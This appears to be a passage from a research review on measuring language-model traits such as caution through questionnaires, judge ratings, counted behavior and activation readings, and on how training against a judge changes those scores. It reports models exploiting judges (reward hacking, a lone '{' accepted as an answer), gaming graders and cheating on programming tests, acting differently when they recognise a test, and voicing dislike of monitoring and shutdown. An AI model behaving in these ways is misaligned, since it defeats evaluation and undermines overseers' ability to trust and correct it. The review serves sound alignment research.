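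In this calculation, more independence always gives more support. Claveau found exceptions using a different measure of partial independence, but Landes showed that this measure is inconsistent in two ways and that the exceptions disappear with a simpler one. Other exceptions remain, but in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes let good instruments make occasional errors too, and found that the thesis fails less often and holds in most realistic cases. Claveau and Grenier (2017) call the thesis, at best, an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

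For a developer, these exceptions probably matter less than the damage from a fault the methods share. The calculations assume a probability for such a fault, and estimating it requires knowing where shared errors come from.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared blind spots is using a single description of the trait. Contreras wrote statements for human raters and judges that covered the same five traits as the questionnaire. The scores can't be compared unless they refer to the same traits, but any gap in a definition then affects every method. Having two people define caution separately would help, though they can still leave out the same thing, as the students who overlooked the same geometric case did.

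Overlapping training data can give the judge and the tested model similar mistaken beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers and found that two models often agree when both are wrong. In one pair with no publicly known connection, the models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models shared more errors, so choosing better judges may make their mistakes harder to notice. Shared errors also make a jury of several judges less independent than one would expect from its size. Shared training data may explain these errors, but so may similarities in design and later training.

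*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind correlated at .74 to .82 across 568 questions. The measure exaggerates the evidence for shared beliefs. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event with a 10% chance happens, every well-informed forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so even perfect forecasters would have closely correlated errors.

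The model may also recognize that it is being tested, since a questionnaire and a card game with stated odds are both plainly tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. If recognition makes a model more careful, its questionnaire answers, its choices in the game and its rated answers could all look more cautious than its ordinary work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

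Activation readings can also differ between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the classifier at the best layer scored above .7, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reading that researchers take during a test therefore describes the model as it is when tested.

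The size of the effect is uncertain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signs of test recognition. This changed safety-relevant behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior.

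### A general theory of how assistants behave

When a model predicts its own behavior, it may be drawing on a general picture of AI assistants rather than on knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models from six developers, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their nine evaluations measured behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, each across a range of conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in each of several academic subjects. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

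When the models predicted their behavior from a description of the situation alone, their predictions correlated only .04 with what they did. When they also saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24. As a control, the researchers showed the models the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. These answers correlated .28 with the models' own behavior, and the difference between .24 and .28 was within the range of chance. The rise to .24 may therefore not reflect self-knowledge.

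Other comparisons point the same way. A model's predictions about itself fit its own behavior (.27) hardly better than they fit other models' behavior (.25). The other models' average prediction about *themselves* correlated .35 with the target model's behavior, better than the target's own predictions did. This last comparison is a little unfair because averaging removes noise, but the control with general agents doesn't have this problem. The result also held when the researchers rewrote the descriptions so that "you" never appeared before the final question.

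Asking a model about itself changed the level of its answers. On evaluations where a high rate means more harm, predictions from a description were 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for agents in general. The models often answered exactly zero for themselves, as if stating a policy, but gave an estimate for agents in general. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, every model answered that it would never misbehave.

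The smaller of these models' predictions of their own demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole also correlated more with one another (.74) than with their own behavior (.35). Training a model on records of its behavior improved its predictions of that behavior but also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training.

A judge may rely on the same general picture, which could explain why self-reported responsiveness followed the judges' ratings more closely than the human ones. Blandfort and Pawar's results don't show this directly, because their correlations are across conditions within a model, not across models. If every model gave the same generic self-description, it couldn't produce a correlation across models, because it wouldn't vary. But a correlation could arise if some models had learned the picture better than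 others, as more capable ones might have.

Errors that models share matter more when a self-report is used as a gate. If every model answers that it would be careful, the reckless ones pass too. A developer who looks only at correlations across models could miss this.

### Which causes affect which pairs

The table shows where each cause is likely to produce shared errors. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, not measurements. Difficult cases can produce shared errors in every pair of methods.

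| Pair | One trait description | Overlapping training data | Recognition of a test | General theory of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report and judge rating | Yes | Yes | If the rated requests look like tests | Yes |
| Self-report and counted behavior | Yes | Little | Yes | Little |
| Self-report and activation reading | Yes | Yes, since one model produces both | If the reading comes from a test | If trait descriptions define the direction |
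| Judge rating and counted behavior | Yes | Little | If the rated requests look like tests | Little |
| Judge rating and activation reading | Yes | Yes | If both use test-like requests | If a judge selected the examples |
| Counted behavior and activation reading | Yes | Little | If the reading comes from a test | Little, if choices define the direction |

Self-reports and judge ratings have the most causes in common, so their agreement is the weakest evidence. Either can also share errors with an activation reading, especially since most procedures for finding a direction in the model's activations rely on a judge.

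Counting behavior is the method least exposed to errors from language and general beliefs, because a fixed rule does the scoring. Someone still has to decide what to count, though, and the tasks are usually easy to recognize as tests. The advantage also disappears if the other method uses the same material, for example when a judge reads transcripts of the card game or researchers build a direction from the choices made in it.

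The two most independent methods may therefore be counting the model's choices in a task and having a judge rate its answers to everyday requests. Both rely on the same description of the trait, but the developer can partly correct for this by having different people define caution for each method. If the requests look like ordinary work, the model's ability to recognize a test should affect the count more than the rating.

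Such pairs may agree only weakly. Self-report and the card task had a correlation of .12 in separate conversations. If they shared nothing but caution and measured it equally well, each would correlate only about .35 with caution, the square root of .12. That is slightly better than in the example with a large shared factor, where each method correlated .3 with the trait, although the correlation of .58 between those methods looks like stronger evidence.

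## What training against one judge does to the other measurements

Suppose a developer measures a model's caution by all four methods, then trains the model for a few hundred rounds with a judge's caution rating as the reward. The rating will almost certainly rise. The other scores may or may not rise with it, depending on what the model learned that raised the rating.

Training may change the trait itself. The judge rates answers higher when the model checks before it acts, so the reward may make checking more common everywhere. The model may instead learn a style that the judge rates highly, such as frequent warnings, and go on acting as before. It may also learn to describe itself as careful. If some training prompts ask how the model would handle a situation, answers such as "I always double-check" earn reward, and the model can repeat them on a questionnaire. The table shows how each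 change should affect the other scores, as inferred from how the methods work.

| What the model learned | Self-report | Human ratings | Counted behavior | Activation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait | Rises, perhaps late | Rise | Rises in many tasks | Rises |
| A style the judge likes | Little change | Rise if people like the style too | Little change, unless the rule counts wording | Rises if the direction reflects the style |
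| A self-description | Rises | Rise where answers mention the model | Uncertain | Rises if trait descriptions define the direction |

Counting behaviors is the best single way to tell a change in the trait from a change in style. Human ratings help less because people read the same text as the judge.

A model's self-report can lag behind a real change in its behavior. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to make choices that fit the randomly generated preferences of various characters. A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well before it could describe those preferences accurately, though it eventually did so without any training in self-report. Smaller models showed no clear sign of learning to describe them. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026),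 self-report did keep up. Models that had become harmful through narrow training described themselves as more harmful, and these descriptions shifted back after corrective training. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the ability to report learned behavior as unreliable in models not trained for it. An unchanged questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence that the trait has stayed the same.

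No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a judge's ratings of a trait and then recorded all four scores. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records judge ratings, activation readings and choices in economic games, but it steers the model rather than training it. GPT-4.1-mini both gives the ratings and extracts the choices from the answers, so these two scores share a component. The evidence about training therefore comes from separate studies, most of which trained models on something other than a trait rating.

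### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

The most detailed evidence about what a model learns from its judge concerns factual questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did 814 complete reinforcement learning runs on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The model could answer a short question or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

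Each judge gave a probability that the answer was correct. When the researchers accepted every answer above .5, one judge passed 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, and one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a .96 probability of being correct.

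Before training, Llama 3.1 8B could name the capitals of 187 former states on a test list that shared no items with the training questions. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. The model answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals. It no longer named the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had answered correctly all 32 times before training, but it still named the capital of Kazakhstan.

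Training had made the model less willing to answer but left its knowledge almost intact. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had refused to answer.

To find out whether those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused 31% of the capitals on the test list. It refused 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected. They repeated the experiment with a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would. With that list, rejecting all twelve raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

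The trained model also distinguished more sharply than its judge between former and present-day states. One judge, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

The usual metrics did not show the loss. Yue and Vance compared the judge-trained models with models that abstained equally often but whose grader had rejected correct answers at random. Out of every 100 new questions, the judge-trained models refused 25.5 that they had been able to answer, compared with 26.6 for the others. The totals were almost the same, but training against the judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories. This happened at the strictest threshold and also at the more lenient one, where Llama lost 42% and 38%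 of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges, while its overall score stayed close to its score at the default threshold.

A jury that took the majority vote of five judges, again accepting 35% of answers, did not solve the problem. The jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it rejected eleven of the twelve crucial answers from one model and ten of the twelve from the other. After training with this jury, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A looser jury rejected only two of the twelve answers from one model and four from the other, but the researchers did not train a model with it.

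### What carries over to traits

Unlike a quiz, caution has no answer key and no single phrase for declining. Yue and Vance tried once, with a refusal task, to test whether such losses occur in open-ended writing, but the judges' rejections did not concentrate in categories, so the question remained open. Their results therefore do not show that training against a caution judge would eliminate a whole category of behavior.

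The reason for these results may also apply to training on trait measurements. The judge is absent when the model answers a new prompt, so the model can use only what it recognizes in the prompt or in its own answer. The model learned little of use from the grader's knowledge of individual answers. Training with graders that knew the correct answers improved about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Wrong answers that a judge had rewarded mostly did not spread beyond the questions on which the model had learned them.

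The effects of training carried over to new questions when the training followed a visible pattern. When the researchers rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and 67% of the effect on training questions reappeared on new ones. When they rejected certain visible kinds of question, 77% to 87% of the effect reappeared. Rejections that followed no visible pattern had almost no effect on new questions.

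A caution judge could teach the model both kinds of pattern. The model could learn a careful tone, because tone is visible in any answer, and it could also learn to be cautious about some subjects but not others. If the judge rewards warnings about medicine but treats warnings about deleting files as padding, the model might become more careful with medicine and less careful with files while its average rating rises. Counted behavior would show this only if the tasks included files, and the card task would not show it at all.

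Yue and Vance suggest having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counting how many it rejects for each kind of question, before training begins. A developer could adapt this check to caution, but people would first have to decide which answers deserve a high rating. The developer could then look for the kinds of situation in which the judge disagrees with those people most.

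### When the judge rewards a style

Even when a judge's ratings of quality agree with people's, training against it can mainly change a model's style. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and acted as its own judge, comparing every pair in both orders. Training rewarded the answers it preferred.

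The judge seemed adequate before training. The researchers tested it on pairs of arguments that people had rated, showing it each pair in both orders. When it chose the same argument both times, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time when people's preference was strongest.

Training increased the model's use of words of necessity, such as "must" and "should", by about one standard deviation between its first and second passes through the dilemmas, but by only .26 standard deviations after an adjustment for answer length. The model also used fewer words such as "because" and "though". Of the features the researchers found had changed, the reward most strongly favored words of necessity.

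On new moral questions, the model became more consistent but no wiser:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice given indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted a questionable framing from the user | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

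A developer who wanted decisiveness would call this a success, but one who wanted better moral judgment would find improvement only on the first two measures, which concern consistency and manner. Consistency is a form of reliability, so training on a judge can improve reliability while validity stays the same or falls. The study has no human ratings of the trained model's answers, so it can't show whether the new style would have convinced readers.

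A simple count can sometimes expose the problem. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a model trained on 240 pairs of answers that a judge had labeled for style. The prompt asked for about 300 characters, but after training the median answer had 75. The researchers caught this with a length check they had planned in advance, before any people evaluated the answers. Adding a small amount of training on ordinary example answers raised the median to 213 and kept the intended style. A count of warnings would not have revealed the drop in length if the short answers still contained warnings.

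Even a real change in how a model behaves in conversation may not extend to tasks. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) cites work by Kutasov and colleagues in which standard alignment training on chat did not carry over well to other settings. Training on synthetic documents affected behavior both in chat and when the model acted as an agent. Training against a caution judge that sees only chat answers is therefore less likely to raise the card-task score, even if the model learns to write more cautious answers.

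### How training changes self-description

Han and colleagues found tidier questionnaire answers after alignment training. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 models before and after post-training, which is everything a developer does after the initial training on text. One scale of their questionnaire covers a warm inner life, with statements about finding joy in little things or being absorbed in something. The other covers distress and other things that developers teach assistants to disclaim, such as uncontrolled emotions or a wish for power.

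The warmth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of .20. It rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average change was positive for all 11 organizations that made the models. The distress score rose by only .04 on average, but changes in individual pairs ranged from −.39 to +.41. The distress score was almost unrelated to model size before post-training (a correlation of .11), but after post-training, larger models tended to score lower (−.42).

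Some models withhold these claims only when they answer as themselves. In an earlier part of the study, the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores endorsed the distress statements at .19 when answering as themselves and at .47 when playing a human. The highest-scoring quarter showed little difference, at .54 and .58. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore interpret the answers as a policy shaped by training. They leave open whether training also changed the behavior the statements describe.

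This is indirect evidence about the effect of a judge's reward. The base models could answer only with a number from the scale, while the post-trained models answered in their usual chat format, which may explain part of the difference. Post-training also combines several methods. For the OLMo models, whose developer releases the intermediate versions, most of the large changes in the distress score came from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, refined those changes. A judge's reward might therefore change self-description less than example answers do.

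Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested example answers directly, without a judge. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions written from one belief about the self: being worthless, unlovable, incapable, or one of their opposites. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and do not claim that the models experience anything.

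The models then chose among six replies to each of 96 situations. On kinds of questions they had not been trained on, such as how they coped or why something had happened, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions did not produce the same pattern. A direction in the activations carried part of the change. Adding it to an untrained model's activations shifted the questionnaire choices by at most 30% to 60% as much as training had.

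Some behavior changed too. Versions trained on reactions from an "incapable" person said "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 points more often than "capable" versions. On questions that both versions could answer, the "incapable" versions said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. "Worthless" versions stated a need of their own less often than "worthy" ones. Both effects appeared in all five sets of models that the researchers tested.

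This makes it harder to check a model's self-description by counting its behavior. A developer who counted "I don't know" answers as a sign of caution would see an increase after training the model to talk as if it were incapable. The questionnaire and the activation reading could also show more caution. All three methods would then agree, even though the model had learned to doubt itself on questions it could answer.

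Of the 17 behavioral measures, several changed with any negative belief, conformity did not change, and one changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted. On established self-report scales, the models' scores became more positive or more negative but did not distinguish worth, connection and competence. By the 1959 standard, the training had produced convergence between some methods but only patchy discrimination between traits.

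A learned self-description does not always spread to behavior. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models on claims of being conscious. The models began to say they disliked having their reasoning monitored and were sad about shutdown, which the training text did not mention, but they remained cooperative on practical tasks. One possible explanation for the difference is that saying "I don't know" and stating a need are statements about the speaker, so they may be closer to self-report than turning over cards is.

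### One model as teacher and judge

Developers often train several traits together as a character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete procedure for this in *Open Character Training* and applied it to three small models and 11 characters, including a loving, a sarcastic and a malicious one.

The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, received about ten first-person statements describing a character and answered prompts in that role. The smaller model answered the same prompts without the description. Training then made the smaller model more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own. In a second stage, each model wrote 10,000 reflections about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on the results. The method therefore deliberately teaches both a style and a self-description.

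Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires because self-reports had proved unreliable. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and GLM 4.5 Air judged from the answer which trait the model had chosen. They used 25,000 such judgments to rank about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of .44 before training and .87 after training for the loving character.

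The rankings, which the researchers describe as revealed preferences, depend on the judgments of GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the teacher. Suppose GLM 4.5 Air associates a loving assistant with many endearments. Its example answers will contain endearments, the smaller models will learn to use them, and GLM 4.5 Air will then classify those models' answers as loving. The three models will also converge, because they all learned from the same teacher. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may be circular and recommend human raters and other judges.

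As a second check, the researchers trained a separate classifier to identify which of the 11 characters had produced an answer, and applied it after trying to make the models drop their roles. In one test, the model had to continue a conversation that began with an ordinary assistant's answer. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the classifier scored .66 to .84 for models trained only on the teacher's answers and .86 to .95 for models also trained on their own reflections. The classifier does not depend on GLM's rating of each answer, but it learned to recognize how the characters write, so its scores mainly show that their writing style persists.

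The standard benchmarks are closer to counted behavior, because a fixed rule scores them from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. The malicious character's description includes giving misleading advice, and training on it lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in all three models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 35.6%. This suggests that training changed more than style. However, for a character described as telling hard truths, accuracy also fell in Qwen, from 54.7% to 47.9%, and did not clearly improve in the other two models. Being candid is different from knowing about misconceptions, but a developer who relied only on the judge would have missed the drop.

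An activation reading might not be independent of the judge either, because a judge usually selects the examples that define the direction, as in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). If the same judge also supplies the reward, the model can learn a style that the judge mistakes for the trait, which can raise both the rating and the reading.

Checking the judge against people does not necessarily rule this out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the judge with people on pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such different answers is weak evidence that the judge and people would agree on the small differences that reinforcement learning rewards.

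### How quickly a model exploits its judge

A developer might hope to stop training before the model starts to exploit the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how soon this exploitation starts, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer.

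Wang measured how far the judge had been fooled by the rise in the share of wrong answers it accepted, relative to the largest possible rise:

fooled fraction = (current share − initial share) / (1 − initial share)

For example, a judge with 3 billion parameters initially accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers and later accepted 86%. The fooled fraction was (.86 − .265) / (1 − .265), or about .81. The table gives results for the smaller model with five of the judges. Skill is the chance that, before training, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

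| Judge | Skill | Rounds until fooled fraction reached .3 | Later fooled fraction | Model's accuracy, start and round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | .74 | 14 | .98 | .33, .09 |
| OLMo-2 7B | .83 | 17 | .85 | .33, .21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .84 | 23 | .67 | .33, .30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | .84 | 17 | .82 | .33, .25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .89 | 49 | .37 | .33, .33 |

Each round used 64 answers, so the model reached this level of exploitation after roughly 900 to 3,200 answers. The best judge delayed and limited the exploitation, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% to about 47%. Judges of similar size differed widely, so a developer cannot choose one by size alone.

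In one planned comparison by Wang, the judge with the larger capability advantage over the model it trained was fooled 3.5 times sooner, contrary to the common view that exploitation depends on how capable the judge is compared with the model. Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, more skillful judges were fooled less deeply (a correlation of −.69). But Wang had too few combinations to separate the effect of the judge's own skill from that of its advantage over the model.

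When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of using the judge's reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had probably held it back. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judge's reward did not cause its lack of progress.

Yue and Vance found that rewarded wrong answers mostly did not carry over to new questions, whereas Wang's judges accepted more and more of the models' answers to new problems. The two results may be compatible. A solution to a mathematics problem contains several lines of reasoning whose form can become more convincing, while the quiz answers were a few words long. Wang also left out the penalty that Yue and Vance used for drifting from the original model.

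The number of rounds may be quite different for traits. A developer has no answer key for caution, so they cannot calculate the fooled fraction. Human ratings would be a noisy substitute for the key.

### The nearest experiment

The closest match to the missing experiment is *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of character training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the original model rarely showed those preferences. Three versions had the same rules but different reasons for following them.

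Each version was first trained on synthetic documents about the rules and then on example answers. For the final 60 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether answers to questions about the rules followed them, and its verdicts served as the reward. The training also included mathematics, programming and ordinary chat.

Afterward, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. When the researchers asked two of the versions why, each gave the reason from its training. The models also gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. They gamed the grading less often on short writing tasks where the way to do so was obvious, such as a thank-you note scored by the number of grateful phrases.

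The change was weaker in tasks further from the training questions. When programming tests contradicted the instructions, the trained models cheated about as often as the original. In simulations that gave the model a chance to take harmful actions, two trained versions took them somewhat more often than the original, and the third about as often. The models lied less on factual questions after training on the documents and example answers, but returned close to the original rate after the rounds with the judge, even though honesty was one of the rules.

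The result for lying suggests that rewarding answers about honesty may not make a model more honest. Each version went through character training only once, and the final rounds included other tasks, so the result does not show that the judge caused the reversal. Claude models also scored most of the evaluations, so the behavioral measures were not fully independent of the reward, though scores from other judges supported the main findings.

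Khursheed and colleagues did not use a standard trait questionnaire, collect human ratings of the traits, or take activation readings. The evidence is weakest for an effect of a judge's reward on activation readings. Wu and colleagues found a common direction after supervised training, but rewarding an answer's visible qualities might not change that direction. The evidence for an effect on self-report is only slightly stronger, because it comes from post-training as a whole and from example answers written in the first person.

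## Training on all the methods at once

In their final stage of training, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model according to one judge's verdicts on whether it followed its rules, and its behavior changed least in the tasks furthest from the training questions. A developer who wants caution everywhere could instead reward the model on all four scores together: the questionnaire, the judge's rating, the card count and the activation reading. Training on every method of a check at once is called joint optimization. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for a trait. The closest evidence comes from training against panels of judges and from studies of how far training on one task spreads to others.

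### The argument for requiring agreement

Call any way of raising a score without the trait an exploit. The case for joint optimization has four premises:

1. Each method has exploits.
2. The exploits differ from method to method.
3. A model that has the trait scores well on every method.
4. Training finds the cheapest way to earn the reward.

If all four hold and there are enough methods, training should produce the trait. Suppose each method has an exploit that takes 2 units of change to learn, while becoming cautious takes 5. A model trained on one method will learn the exploit. A model trained on all four methods would need 8 units to learn the separate exploits, so becoming cautious would take less change. But a single exploit that worked on all four methods and took 3 units would take even less.

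A similar hope failed in earlier work on honesty. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to train a "reporter" that answers truthfully from another model's internal state, instead of saying what a human observer would believe. One proposal rewarded reporters for giving more variable answers. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits what the human can see. If imitating the human is much simpler than translating the internal state, this strategy is too, so the extra requirement changes the exploit but doesn't make honesty the simpler solution.

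### Exploits for one method and exploits for all

Plenty of evidence shows that single methods can be exploited. Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to change a model's self-report without changing its card play. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a judge that accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems. Models trained against activation readings can learn to produce the desired reading while keeping the behavior.

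Fixed rules can be exploited too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The program replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, so the software gave everything a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was near the average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program adopted the placeholder.

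It is less clear whether exploits differ from method to method. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found some exploits that were specific to one judge and others that judges shared. Models trained against a weak judge gained reward that a panel of three judges from different families did not confirm, so those exploits worked mainly on the weak judge. Training against stronger judges largely removed that problem, but judges using the rubric then preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in rewards. A model can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out under every judge that uses it.

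For caution, a single description of the trait could play the same role in all four methods. A model could also exploit several methods at once when the description is correct. For example, a model that recognizes tests could be careful only in tests. Kocielnik and colleagues also built combined directions that moved self-report and card play together, although no single trait seemed to control both.

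### Traits that one of the methods misses

The argument also holds only if making the model more cautious raises every score. Some evidence suggests that one internal change can affect many tasks. Zhang, Wang and Su steered a model with personality features and measured its performance in social scenarios that call for abilities such as teamwork and emotional regulation. Each trait produced its own pattern of gains and losses, broadly similar to the patterns found in people.

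Self-report is the weakest of these methods. Contreras found no positive correlation between how guarded models said they were and how guarded people judged them to be, and models can learn a preference well before they can describe it. If being more cautious doesn't raise a model's questionnaire score, rewarding that score only rewards the model for describing itself differently. This adds another measure the model can exploit without training it to be more cautious.

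### What training finds first

"Cheapest" suggests that training compares all the possible solutions. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already produces and the reward already accepts. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a prediction. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using judges that compared its answers with a reference answer, and tracked 14 empty responses such as "{" or "Thought process:". For each they calculated what they call its exposure:

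exposure = how often the model gives the response × how often the judge accepts it

The untrained model almost never gave such responses (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first taught it to give each one at a chosen rate. In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model began to exploit at least one of them. In all 12, the first response it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That response was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model gave most often in only 2. When a response had twice the exposure, the model began to exploit it in about half the time.

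Suppose, for simplicity, that all four methods for caution score the same attempts. The model is careful in 2% of its attempts, and these always pass. In another 20%, it only makes a show of care. If the judge alone decides and accepts half of the shows, then out of 1,000 attempts, training rewards 100 shows and 20 cases of real care. If all four methods must accept, and only 15% of the shows pass, training rewards 30 shows and 20 cases of real care. Requiring agreement removes most of the exploit's advantage, but the exploit is still rewarded more often, so training will probably still strengthen it first.

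Even if the model first learns a different response, real care might replace it later in training. In three of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model settled on one response and later switched to another that the judge accepted more often. This switch can happen only if the model still produces the better response, and in one run it had stopped doing so. Training can also miss an exploit. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which researchers gave judges eight deliberate biases. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

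Requiring four methods to agree makes rewards rarer, which could cause training to more strongly reinforce any exploit that passes. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the exploit was often the only rewarded answer among the eight the model gave. The training method compares answers within each group, so it reinforces a success more strongly when the other answers fail.

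### A separate habit for each format

Unlike a panel of judges, who all read the same answer, the four methods for caution use very different material, such as questionnaire items, a card game and ordinary requests. A model could therefore learn a separate habit for each. It might choose low ratings on questionnaires, turn over few cards in the game, and add warnings to advice. These habits would raise every score that depends on the model's outputs, but the model might still delete a user's files without checking. Experiments by Yue and Vance suggest that a model could learn such separate habits, because what their models learned carried over to new questions when it followed a visible pattern, and a test's format is easy to see.

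However, narrow training often changes more than it needs to. When Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions to everyday events, the shift on other kinds of question was 0.70 to 1.38 times as large as the shift on the trained kind, depending on the model. A statistical description with one common pattern of change predicted a new model's answers as well as one with a separate pattern for each kind of question. When they presented the same training sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet, 51% to 61% of the spread to other kinds of question remained. Most of this evidence comes from one questionnaire, though, so the kinds of question differed more in content than in method.

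Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave broadly, supports the same conclusion. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a version of one model that learned the narrow task without the broad harm. They tried 29 learning schedules, and none produced a model that fit the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The training also shifted the model's activations in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated ones. If training could easily produce a patchwork, one of these schedules might have done so.

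However, the spread is uneven. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure. A card game and a questionnaire share less structure than two requests for advice, so training on one may affect the other less.

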